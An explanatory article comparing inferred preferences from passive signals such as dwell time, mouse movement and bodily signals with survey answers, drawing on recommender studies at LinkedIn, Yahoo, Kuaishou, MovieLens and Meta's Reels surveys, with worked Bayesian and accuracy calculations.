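# Inferring what users want from their behaviour and bodily signals, compared with asking them

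## What passive sensing is and how a preference is inferred from it

Passive sensing means recording what people do, or what happens in their bodies, when they do not mean to communicate anything by it. A passive signal is one such trace, like the seconds someone spends on a page or a change in pulse. Companies and researchers use these signals to infer what a person wants, such as which article they would like to see next, which of two chatbot answers they preferred, or whether a product appeals to them. The obvious alternative is to ask the person.

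Passive signals can look the same whether or not someone likes what they are watching. Suppose a woman opens a recommended video because the first seconds look promising, keeps watching in the hope that it will improve, and swipes on after forty seconds, when she realises she never wanted it. Another viewer may enjoy the same forty seconds, and the app's record of the two would be identical. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) use "tolerance" to mean carrying on with something after losing interest in it, as the woman did. In one of their surveys, 59% of 2,879 respondents said they feel frustrated or annoyed, or that they have wasted their time, when they spend a good while on a recommendation and then find they are not interested. The respondents came through a Chinese site for software developers, so the figure may not apply to other people,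 and it does not measure how often such episodes happen.

### Three kinds of passive signal

The signals that companies collect on the largest scale are those of time and attention. The main one is dwell time, which is how long a person stays on an item such as an article, post or video. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members, uses it. For every post that might appear in a member's feed, a model predicts the probabilities of several actions, including "Long Dwell" (staying on the post beyond a threshold that depends on the type of post) and "Contribution" (a like, comment or share). The system then ranks the posts by a weighted combination of these probabilities. Likes and comments are deliberate, so the ranking mixes passive signals with things that members meant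 to do. This mixture is usually called engagement, which means recorded interactions with content, including clicks, replies, likes, shares and time spent.

Small movements are the path of the mouse, scrolling, and the direction of the eyes. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both mouse and gaze while paid workers read chatbot answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, they describe mouse movement as readily available at scale and eye tracking as not yet widely accessible. A web page can log the pointer with no extra equipment, whereas tracking gaze requires a camera, the user's permission to switch it on, and a calibration step. We can't tell from a signal's availability how many companies keep it.

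Bodily signals include facial expression, voice, heart rate and brain activity. Many people already wear a pulse sensor and carry a camera, and Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions and gestures. So far, though, attempts to infer from bodily signals whether someone wants something have mostly been made in studies, and some of the equipment would be hard to use outside a laboratory. Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, fitted 21 people with caps of 32 electrodes and showed them product recommendations in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. A classifier trained on each person's own recordings could tell one category of product from another about 55% of the time at best, where guessing gives 50%. The categories described how a product related to a search query (an exact match, a substitute, a complement, or irrelevant), which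 is different from whether the person liked it.

### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a rating, a survey answer, a setting or a sentence. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person does. The term "revealed preference" comes from economics and is a little misleading, because the observer has to infer the preference. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker point out in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* that a long viewing time can mean the person was interested, had trouble understanding the content, or was distracted by something else. Even a purchase can mislead, since the shopper may have bought the item for a friend or may later regret it.

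Engineers who build recommender systems usually make a similar distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Jannach and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. For example, someone who gives a film four stars may only want a reminder for themselves, not to instruct the system. Authors also apply the labels differently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, count a heart emoji under a chatbot's answer as an implicit signal. But the user has to press and hold the message and then choose the heart, which makes it much closer to a rating than to a passive signal.

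Recommender research began with stated preferences. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) trace the shift away from these through Netflix, in whose prize competition researchers tried to predict viewers' star ratings for films. Netflix engineers later argued that ranking films by predicted stars can leave out some that a member would want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

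A more practical reason for the change is that few users answer questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one response for every 10,000 views, whereas dwell time is available for every view. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a heart on roughly 0.1% of the model's messages. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of chatbot users willing to give explicit feedback at 1 to 3%, a figure that Chang and colleagues repeat. It should be treated with some caution because Wang and colleagues took it from an earlier source and did not measure it themselves. They add that the people who do respond tend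 to hold extreme opinions, which would make their answers unrepresentative. Even research volunteers may not reply. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the team behind POPROX, a news recommender with volunteer readers, got very low engagement with its weekly surveys and is considering whether to offer an incentive.

Few people answer, partly because rating takes effort and, as Jannach and colleagues note, users may see no immediate benefit from it. Companies also limit how often they ask because they fear annoying people. Li and colleagues regard some interruption as inevitable whenever a questionnaire appears, and *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan and Weng, 2019) describes how LinkedIn tried to gather enough answers without simply sending each member more surveys. The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than its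 popularity suggests. Chang and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues for the claim that frequent requests can lower satisfaction, but that experiment varied the recommender, not the number of requests. Platforms also cause some of the scarcity themselves. *USM* (2024), an account of surveys inside a short-video feed, attributes the shortage of negative feedback to the limited visibility of the options for giving it.

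Zhao and colleagues found that recommending films by predicted actions instead of predicted ratings increased both positive and negative actions. Their 2017 experiment on MovieLens, a film information site, had about 250 users for each of six recommenders. One recommender ranked films by the star rating it predicted. Another ranked them by the predicted chance of a positive action, which meant a high rating, a click for details or an addition to a wishlist. The estimated share of front-page views that led to a positive action was 7.4% under the rating-based recommender and 14.7% under the action-based one. The share that led to a negative action (a low rating or a click on "not interested") was also higher under the action-based recommender, at 5.2% compared with 2.0%. Users' reported satisfaction did not differ significantly, but with around 60 answers per question for each recommender,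 the survey could have detected only a fairly large difference.

### From a signal to a guess

Inferring a preference from a passive signal is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers of a news app like 30% of the articles they open. This is the base rate, the share of all items that a person wants, before any signal is considered. Suppose they also spend a long time on 60% of the articles they like and 25% of those they dislike, perhaps because an article was confusing or infuriating, or because they left it open while doing something else.

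Articles that readers like and also read for a long time make up 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 of the total. Articles that they dislike and read for a long time make up 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. Long reads of either sort therefore come to 0.355 of the total, and the chance that a long read points to a liked article is:

P(liked | long read) = P(long read | liked) × P(liked) / P(long read) = 0.18 / 0.355 ≈ 0.51

The long read raises the estimated probability that the reader liked the article from 30% to 51%, but an app that concluded the reader liked it would still be wrong almost half the time. A short read lowers the estimate to 0.12 / 0.645, or about 19%.

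Now suppose that readers like only 10% of the articles and otherwise behave as before. The probability that a reader liked an article, given a long read, becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.225), or about 21%, so a reader who spends a long time on an article now probably disliked it. The ratio of 60% to 25% is still 2.4, and a long read multiplies the odds of liking by 2.4 whatever those odds were. Odds of 3 to 7 become roughly even, while odds of 1 to 9 become 2.4 to 9. Interpreting a signal in a given case therefore requires knowing how common liking is, as well as how strongly the signal goes with liking.

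Engineers at a large platform train a model on past records to output a probability, rather than working this sum for each article. LinkedIn's model predicts the probability of a long dwell, so the ranking, as Hertel and colleagues describe it, contains no separate estimate of whether the member liked the post. The weight that a long dwell receives in the final score reflects the judgement that it is worth having.

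The 60% and the 25% also vary in real life. Hertel and colleagues found that when a member spends more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session, they are more likely to spend a long time on later posts in that session too. The researchers treat this as a technical problem in training the model, but it also suggests that dwell time partly reflects how much time or patience a member has that day. An observer who overlooked this would mistake the effect of a free afternoon for interest in the posts. More data would help with this, but there are formal limits to what behaviour alone can establish about preferences.

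### How researchers score the guesses

If the news app treats every long read as a liked article and every short read as a disliked one, then with the original base rate of 30%, a thousand articles would divide as follows.

| | Reader liked it | Reader disliked it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long read (app guesses "liked") | 180 | 175 | 355 |
| Short read (app guesses "disliked") | 120 | 525 | 645 |
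| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Precision is how often the system was right when it guessed that a person wanted an item, here 180 times out of 355, or 51%, the same as the Bayes figure. Recall is the share of wanted items that the system identified, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all guesses, wanted or not wanted, that were right, here 180 plus 525 out of 1,000, or 70.5%.

Accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to misread. An app that ignored reading time and always guessed "disliked" would be right about 700 articles in 1,000, so using the signal adds only half a percentage point. At a base rate of 10%, the long-read rule's accuracy rises to 73.5%, but its precision drops to 21%, and always guessing "disliked" would be 90% accurate. An accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the base rate. When the task is to predict which of two answers a person preferred,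 and neither position wins much more often than the other, the baseline is about 50%. Chang and colleagues' predictions should be compared with that baseline; their accuracy improved from 55% to 64% once they added mouse and gaze data to the text.

Somebody has to fill in the table's "liked" and "disliked" columns. Researchers score their guesses against a measure they call the ground truth, and in most studies of this kind that measure is itself a stated preference. Chang and colleagues asked their workers which answer they preferred and scored the predictions against the replies. Li and colleagues ask Kuaishou's users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and treat the reply as the user's true satisfaction. There are exceptions. Koutroumpas and colleagues used relevance labels that came with a shopping dataset. LinkedIn can check its predictions of long dwell against how long users then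 dwell on the posts, which tests whether the model predicts behaviour but doesn't show whether anyone liked the posts. But a researcher who wants to claim that a passive signal tracks what people want has nearly always had to ask some of them. The 60% and the 25% in the news example would also have to come from asking people.

The test therefore already relies on asking, and any errors in people's answers affect the score. To validate the answers, Li and colleagues checked them against behaviour and found that users who said they were satisfied with a video also showed more positive behaviour on it than they usually do. This is only partly reassuring, because the project began from the view that behaviour is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction.

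Kuaishou asks the question only of people who have watched at least seven seconds of a video or half of its length, so that they have something to judge. The ground truth therefore excludes videos that users swipe away at once. Users presumably liked those least, so the share of satisfied answers will tend to overstate how often users are satisfied across the whole feed.

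## Time spent reading: dwell time in news and search

Research on reading time as a sign of interest began on Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups. Oard and Kim's *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* describes a 1994 experiment in which Morita and Shinoda followed eight Usenet readers for six weeks and found a strong correlation between how long they spent on a message and how they rated it. Morita and Shinoda also simulated a filter that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant, and it achieved better precision and recall than a filter based on the readers' own ratings. In a later trial with volunteers in a small set of discussion groups, Konstan and colleagues found that recommendations based on reading time could be nearly as accurate as those based on ratings.

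The pattern did not carry over easily to search. In *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction*, Kelly and Belkin (2001) looked for it in the records of six people who had searched a document collection for material on assigned topics. The searchers opened 561 documents and spent an average of 27.6 seconds on those they saved and 25.6 seconds on those they did not. Times varied so much between documents (the standard deviation was about 25 seconds) that chance could easily explain the gap. Kelly and Belkin suggest that the results differed from the Usenet findings because the tasks differed. Usenet readers had presumably joined groups that interested them and only had to read, whereas the searchers had to find and save documents on unfamiliar topics within a time limit.

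A searcher may also need very little time to recognise a useful document. Oard and Kim describe a study of journal articles in which every article that people printed was relevant, yet they had spent only a short time on many of them, perhaps because they meant to read the paper copy.

Search researchers settled on a rule of thumb that a click on a result counts as satisfied if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. The rule is easy to apply to millions of clicks, but it assumes that 30 seconds means the same thing on every page.

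### Correcting for the device, the page and the task

Yahoo's engineers faced a version of this problem on the company's home page, where people read articles, clicked through slideshows and watched videos, on phones as well as desktop computers. Yi, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Clicks*, described a way to put all these times on one scale. Dwell times are very uneven, with many short visits and a few extremely long ones, but their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. For each combination of device and content type, the engineers therefore calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm of dwell time. A visit of t seconds then receives the score:

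z = (log t − μ) / σ

The score shows how unusually long or short the visit was compared with others of the same kind. The engineers converted it back into seconds by finding the time on an article that would have the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical visit lasts 40 seconds for a slideshow on a phone and 80 seconds for an article, and that one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of the time for both. Someone who spends 80 seconds on the slideshow has stayed twice as long as usual, which gives z = 1, so the system treats the visit like 160 seconds on an article.

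Yahoo's engineers then trained models to predict the adjusted time and rank items by it. In tests on past data, these models ranked items somewhat better than a model that learned from clicks alone. In a live test, the dwell-time model also attracted more clicks. The engineers again measured success by clicks and time, so the tests could not establish whether readers were happier with what they got.

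The formula treats all articles on the same device alike, however long or difficult they are. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) studied these differences in the logs of a large search engine in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*. One person searched for a type of aneurysm, spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and, according to the people who assessed the logs, left dissatisfied. Another wanted a side dish to go with chicken and was satisfied after 19 seconds. The 30-second rule would count the first person as satisfied and the second as dissatisfied.

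Kim and colleagues grouped clicks by topic, query type and reading level, and estimated the distribution of dwell times for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks in each group. Dwell times became more typical of satisfied than of dissatisfied clicks at around 160 seconds on easy pages, around 175 seconds on moderately difficult pages and over 200 seconds on difficult pages. A model that used these distributions predicted satisfaction significantly better than one that used dwell time alone.

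Replacing the 30-second rule with a 160-second rule would be a mistake, because the base rate matters here too. The researchers built their data so that half the clicks were satisfied, but in the sample that the assessors rated, 82.8% were. At the crossing point, a dwell time is equally common among satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, so observing it leaves the probability of satisfaction unchanged, at about 83% in ordinary use. A dwell time would have to be nearly five times as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones before dissatisfaction became the better guess.

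The labels also deserve some scepticism. The assessors were judging other people's searches. For the larger dataset behind the distributions, the researchers labelled a click as dissatisfied whenever the person then rephrased the query, so they were using one behaviour to interpret another.

Reading time also depends on what someone is trying to do. Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display time as implicit feedback*, found that display time differed significantly between tasks and between users. White and Kelly (2006) compared algorithms whose time thresholds depended on the task, the user, both or neither. According to *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features*, adjusting the threshold to the task improved the results. To make that adjustment, a search engine would first have to infer the task.

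Layout and loading time can also lengthen a visit, so Kim and colleagues gave their model the page's length, loading time and mix of HTML tags, the codes that structure a web page. Distraction is harder to account for. Kim and colleagues measured the time from one click to the next click or query, so a phone call in between would count as reading. Yahoo's logging could stop timing when a reader switched to another window, but not when the reader looked away from an open page.

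Confusion, which Jannach and colleagues also gave as a reason for long viewing times, is the hardest to correct for. A reading-level score describes only the page, so it sets the same threshold for a doctor and a worried patient reading the same medical article. A patient who spends two minutes on the article may be absorbed or confused, and none of these corrections can distinguish the two.

### How article recommenders use dwell time now

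Recent systems mostly use dwell time alongside clicks. In *ORCA*, Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason, that a click shows only that a title was tempting. Clickbait gets many clicks but short visits, so a system that also predicts dwell time can rank it lower. Following common practice, they divide the logarithm of dwell time into eight bands and train a model to predict both whether a person will click and which band the visit will fall into.

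*ORCA* found that models trained to predict both clicks and dwell time predict too many very short and very long visits and too few in between. Its data contained 7.7 click labels for every dwell-time label, so the models learned mostly about clicks and used them as a shortcut for predicting dwell time. A model might learn, for example, that titles with many clicks lead to short visits, and so underestimate the reading time of a good article with an attractive title. *ORCA* estimates the harmful influence of clicks on dwell-time predictions and subtracts it, which improved measures of dwell-time prediction by 10.6% on average without making the click predictions worse.

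Reading time is still hard to predict. On the two datasets from a working article recommender, the corrected models identified on average about 30% of the visits in each band, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight bands. Even a perfect score would not show that people liked what they read, and the same is true of LinkedIn's predictions of long dwell.

Video platforms have the advantage of knowing how long each video lasts. *DADF* (2026) lists several methods that use this information, including one that estimates how long a person would have watched if the video had not ended. The simplest approach compares each viewing only with viewings of videos of similar length. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) accepts that this corrects for length, but argues that it does little about other distortions, such as a video's popularity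 or people's differing viewing habits. Watch time on Facebook Reels and reading time on chatbot answers have the same problem.

### More browsing without more satisfaction

Better measurement would not settle whether a recommender should pursue engagement at all. A MovieLens experiment by Zhao and colleagues is relevant, although it did not use reading time. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to rating-based or action-based recommenders that used the same basic algorithm, and let participants leave the experiment at any time. Predicting actions instead of ratings increased both positive and negative actions.

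MovieLens users come largely to rate films, and a year's training data contained about 2.1 million ratings and 2 million positive actions. This made the comparison unusually fair to stated preferences, because on most sites a rating-based system would have too little data.

Users of the action-based recommender viewed the front page an average of 13.1 times during their month in the experiment, compared with 9.6 times for users of the rating-based one. They also opened more of the pages that list further recommendations (72.6 compared with 41.8). The number of visits to the site did not differ significantly, so the extra activity came mainly from more browsing per visit. However, their average satisfaction was not significantly higher (3.03 compared with 2.89).

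Across the experiment, people who opened more of the further pages tended to be less satisfied, though a company that measured only page views would regard the extra page views as a clear success. No other measure of activity reliably predicted satisfaction. The relationship is a correlation, and some people may be both restless and hard to please, but it fits the idea that much of the browsing came from people who had not yet found a film.

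Zhao and colleagues also tested a recommender that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions. It kept most of the increase in positive actions on the front page, but its users opened 48.4 further pages, which was not significantly more than under the rating-based system. Another recommender was trained to bring people back within a week but didn't significantly increase returns. Its users reported the lowest average satisfaction of the six groups, although this difference wasn't significant either.

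In the experiment, a banner brought in too few answers, so the researchers switched to a pop-up. They prompted each person at most twice and did not test the downsides of asking often.

### Why the same depth fits a satisfied and a disappointed searcher

Stopping early isn't necessarily a good sign, even though further browsing can be a bad one. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) shows why, using a mathematical model of a person who works through a ranked list of results.

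The searcher in the model doesn't know in advance how good the results are. Inspecting one costs a fixed amount of time and attention, and reveals exactly how relevant that result is. It also tells her something about the rest, since a poor first result suggests that the whole page is poor. She can stop at any point and take the best result so far, or fall back on an alternative outside the list, such as another site. Higher results are more promising and cost no more to inspect, so she goes from the top down and only has to decide when to stop. Ma proves that her best policy is to stop as soon as:

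M − m ≥ α + κ

Here M is the value of the best option she has so far, including the fallback, and m is her current estimate of the page's average quality. Ma calls the difference between them the lead. On the other side, α is the advantage she expects the next result to have because of its position, and κ is a margin that reflects the net gain she might get from another look.

The lead can grow because she finds something good, which raises M, or because she finds something bad, which lowers m. In Ma's illustration, the searcher initially expects an average quality of 0, her fallback is worth −0.5, and each inspection lowers her payoff by 0.15. She expects the first result to be worth 0.3, and moves her estimate of the page by half the difference between 0.3 and what she finds. Under Ma's simpler, one-step-ahead version of the rule, which gives nearly the same behaviour, she stops after the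 first result if her lead is at least 1.07.

| Value of first result | Best option so far (M) | New estimate of page (m) | Lead | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0, the result | 0.85 | 1.15 | Stops and takes the result |
| 0.5 | 0.5, the result | 0.10 | 0.40 | Inspects the second result |
| −3.0 | −0.5, the fallback | −1.65 | 1.15 | Stops and takes the fallback |

An excellent first result and a terrible one produce the same lead and the same record that the user inspected one result. A mediocre result keeps the user looking, which would be consistent with the dissatisfied users browsing MovieLens.

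How often an early stop means the search ended well depends on the value of the fallback. With the values above, Ma's formulas give a 14% chance that the first result is good enough to end the search and a 1% chance that it is bad enough to, so about 91% of the searches that stop there end well. If the fallback is worth 0.5, perhaps because the searcher knows another good site, the chance of a good stop is still 14% but the chance of a bad one rises to 21%, so only about 40% of one-result searches end well. The search engine records the same depth in both cases and usually has no record of the fallback.

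Purchases help distinguish searchers who stop because they found something good from those who stop because they are disappointed, since the disappointed ones leave without buying. More data on depth alone wouldn't separate the two groups. Ma mentions completed bookings and long reads as other events that could play the same role. A booking is fairly clear evidence that the person chose the item, but a long read is as ambiguous as any other measure of dwell time, and a news site often has no stronger evidence.

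How far down the results someone reads still gives some information about the results themselves. Someone who reaches the fourth result has probably not found anything outstanding in the first three, and Ma uses this inference to train a ranking system. On public logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, the method produced rankings closer to experts' judgements than comparable methods trained on clicks did. Under Ma's model, however, a very accurate ranking would lead everyone to stop at the first result, so the search engine would get no evidence about the occasional better result further down.

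Real searchers sometimes skip or misjudge results, which the searcher in the model never does. In the model, depth is the number of results inspected, and Ma extends the conclusion to dwell time without modelling how long a person spends on each result. The extension is plausible, since a person can spend a minute on a page either because it answers the question or because it takes that long to find out that it doesn't.

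## Facebook Reels: inferred interest checked against survey answers

Watch time on a short video is as ambiguous as reading time on a web page, and collecting more of it doesn't make it less ambiguous. Facebook has tried asking a small sample of Reels viewers about the videos they have just seen, and training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta, Facebook's owner, described this system, the User True Interest Survey, on its engineering blog in January 2026. The published figures can be used to work out how good Meta's earlier guesses about people's interests were.

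### How a few answers become a guess about everyone

Meta shows a single question in the feed during randomly selected viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers every day.

Random selection is useful because behavioural data come disproportionately from the most active people. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement on a platform. Their paper reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from five of them said their platforms already used surveys about individual posts or videos.

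Meta can choose whom to ask but not who replies, so it gives some answers more weight than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frequent users answer 4% of the questions they see and occasional users answer 1%. Counting each occasional user's answer four times would correct for the difference in response rates. It would not correct for differences between the occasional users who reply and those who don't. If they reply mainly when a video annoys them, their answers will overstate how often videos annoy occasional users, and the weighting will count each of those answers four times.

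Meta then reduces the five-point answers to yes or no, which simplifies the modelling and removes some of the noise in how people use the scale. Meta does not state in the blog post which answers count as a yes. A different cutoff, such as counting a 3 as yes instead of no, would change every figure that follows.

The model that predicts survey answers is a small addition to Facebook's main ranking model, which already estimates how likely a viewer is to take various actions on a video. The small model combines these estimates with information about the viewer's behaviour and the video to predict the probability that the viewer would answer yes. For instance, it might give more weight to a long expected watch time when the viewer is also likely to share the video. Since the inputs exist for every viewer and video, the model can score videos for people who have never seen the survey question.

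Meta uses the scores at two stages. When the system assembles a shortlist of videos, the scores help build a profile of each viewer's interests and serve as training labels for other models that search for suitable videos. Because these labels are predicted survey answers, those models will inherit any errors in the predictions. When the system then ranks the shortlist, videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down.

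### What the accuracy figures imply

Before the survey, Meta used rules to sort content into predefined interest clusters and inferred a person's interests from the clusters they had engaged with. Lv, Hogg and colleagues, who built the new model, describe this method in an abstract in *Wednesday Poster Session*, from the 2025 ACM RecSys conference on recommender systems. They warn that it can create a feedback loop. If someone watches a few football clips, the system may show them more football, and watching some of those clips adds to the evidence that they are interested in football.

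Meta scored both the rules and the new model against survey answers.

| | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta did not publish the base rate, the share of videos that viewers said matched their interests, but it follows from the other three figures. Call the base rate b, accuracy A, precision P and recall R. The system can make two kinds of error. It misses wanted videos, which make up b(1 − R) of the total, and it picks unwanted ones, which make up bR(1 − P)/P. Together these errors must equal 1 − A, so:

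b = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The base rate works out to 39.2% from the old rules' figures (0.405 / 1.032) and 39.4% from the new model's (0.285 / 0.724). The closeness of these rates suggests that Meta tested the old rules and the new model on the same or very similar answers. With a base rate of about 39%, a thousand videos would divide roughly as follows.

| | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
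|---|---|---|
| Picked, and the viewer wanted it | 178 | 260 |
| Picked, but the viewer did not want it | 191 | 151 |
| Not picked, but the viewer wanted it | 215 | 133 |
| Not picked, and the viewer did not want it | 416 | 456 |

Videos picked at random would have matched viewers' interests about 39% of the time, so the old rules' picks were only about nine percentage points better than chance. Answering "no" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The rules still had some use, because a system that always answers "no" cannot recommend anything, but they were a weak guide. A pick by the old rules multiplied the odds that the viewer wanted the video by about 1.4, compared with 2.4 for a long read in the invented news app and about 2.7 for a pick by the new model.

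The new model's picks are 24 points better than random ones, but more than a third are still wrong. The figures imply a correlation with viewers' answers of about 0.14 for the old rules' guesses and about 0.41 for the new model's. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where one platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the real ones. This suggests that Meta's result is respectable, but the comparison is rough because the platforms may have asked different questions and used different scales.

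Precision in identifying people's interests rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Social Media Today reported that Meta's recommendations had gone from 48.3% alignment with people's true interests to more than 70%, but this compares the old precision with what appears to be the new accuracy. The 48.3% measured the rules for identifying interests, not the whole Reels feed, which also depended on predicted likes, watch time and other signals.

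It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from asking people, because Meta replaced fixed rules with a trained model and trained that model on survey answers at the same time. A fairer test of the survey would compare this model with one that had the same inputs but learned to predict likes or watch time, and Meta reports no such comparison. Still, without the survey Meta would not have known how poor the rules were.

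Meta also tested the new model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. These results are more persuasive than the accuracy figures because people gave new answers about a feed that the model had changed. But the blog post doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test. If the 5.4% is a relative change and a high rating means the same as a yes, the share of videos that matched people's interests went from about 39% to about 41%. A much larger change would be surprising, because the model's score is one input among many and the boost is modest.

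### Which question predicts that people come back

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared the interest question with two others that a platform could ask. The researchers all work at Meta, but they describe the platform only as a large social media app. They collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Question | Answers |
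|---|---|
| How likely or unlikely are you to return to [the platform] to view more posts like this? | 63,708 |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 |

The questions appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped, whereas Kuaishou never shows its question to people who swipe away at once. The researchers weighted the answers by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. They also interviewed eight people about the new question on returning, who generally understood it and could tell it from the other two.

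Answers to the three questions overlapped but were far from interchangeable. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, intent to return correlated at 0.63 with whether the videos were worth the user's time and at 0.58 with whether they matched the user's interests. Intent to return was more closely related to being worth the time for learning and DIY videos, and to matching interests for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion.

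Bakhshi and colleagues then measured how much people's behaviour revealed about their intent to return. They used mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y it is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of values and compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the sum is zero. In the invented news app, articles that readers liked and read for a long time made up 0.18 of the total. If liking and reading time were unrelated, that share would be 0.355 × 0.30, or about 0.11. Adding the terms for all four combinations gives about 0.08 bits. Without the reading time, the uncertainty about whether a reader liked an article is 0.88 bits, so knowing the reading time removes about 9% of it.

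Every engagement signal in the study, including likes, shares and watch time, had less than 0.15 mutual information with the intent-to-return answer. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) concluded in an earlier version that intentions "cannot be inferred from observed engagement alone". In the published version, it makes the weaker claim that engagement does not fully capture them, and adds that surveys and behaviour are different kinds of measurement.

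A signal with a low score can still be useful. A long read in the news app scores only 0.08 but raises the estimated chance of liking from 30% to 51%. The researchers also measured each signal separately, whereas a model can combine many weak ones. Their own ranking system depends on combining signals because it has to predict the answers of people who were never asked.

The main test was whether a person's survey answer helped predict if they would return the next day. The baseline model's inputs included 28 days of past engagement, activity on the same day and how the person had interacted with the video. It was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests gave 78.2%, and adding the answer about time well spent gave 78.0%. Neither was a significant improvement.

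Accuracy depends partly on how many people return anyway, so the researchers also reported the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who returned than to a random person who didn't. When the model also used people's answers about returning, this chance rose from 0.83 to 0.86 overall, and from 0.63 to 0.70 among people with little recorded activity.

It isn't very surprising that a question about returning predicts returning best. The answers may partly reflect habit, since someone who opens the app every morning might answer "very likely" under almost any video. They must also have added something that wasn't in the logs, perhaps plans for the next day or growing boredom with the app, because the baseline model already had a month of the person's habits.

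### Small effects in the live feed

To use the survey answers in the feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would say they were likely to return. They left out people who chose the neutral option because including them made the predictions worse. Leaving them out helps the model separate clear cases, but in the live feed it also has to score videos that the viewer would have no strong view about.

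The system then adjusts each video's ranking score according to the predicted probability p. If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If p is below 0.38, it loses an amount proportional to 0.38 − p, so a video at 0.08 loses thirty times as much as one at 0.37. Videos in between keep their original score. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would be ones people were likely to return for. At the lower threshold, they aimed for 60% of demotions to be correct, so about two in five demoted videos would have drawn a positive answer.

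A 14-day experiment compared this system with the existing one. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| How often people skipped videos | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| How often people liked videos | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% ± 0.039 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% ± 1.3 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% ± 0.095 |
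| Content that people reported | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% ± 0.075 |

The paper describes the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage makes sense for it. Sessions increased by three for every 10,000, with an interval from just above zero to nearly six. The paper lists only the statistically significant changes, so a reader can't tell how many other measures stayed the same.

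Complaints fell by much more than visits rose. This is possibly because the system is better at removing videos that irritate people than at finding ones that bring them back, but the experiment did not test the boost and the demotion separately.

The two Meta projects are good evidence that asking a few people can improve guesses about everyone. The survey does not need to reach most users, because the model uses the answers to learn which patterns of behaviour go with a yes. But the method works less well for people with little recorded activity. Among them, answering "very likely" was the strongest positive predictor of return after same-day activity, adding 8.3 percentage points to the predicted probability. That gain came from asking them directly. A model has little behaviour from which to infer their answers, and Meta lists users with sparse histories among those it still needs to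 serve better.

### Is the company still selecting for return visits?

A critic could reply that the survey changes the evidence Meta uses but not its goal. Meta reports that every use of the interest model improved retention (whether people keep coming back) and that the resulting feed "encourages repeat visits". Lv and colleagues likewise present a feeling that "this app knows me!" as a way to achieve long-term retention. Bakhshi and colleagues started from retention and worked backwards to design their question.

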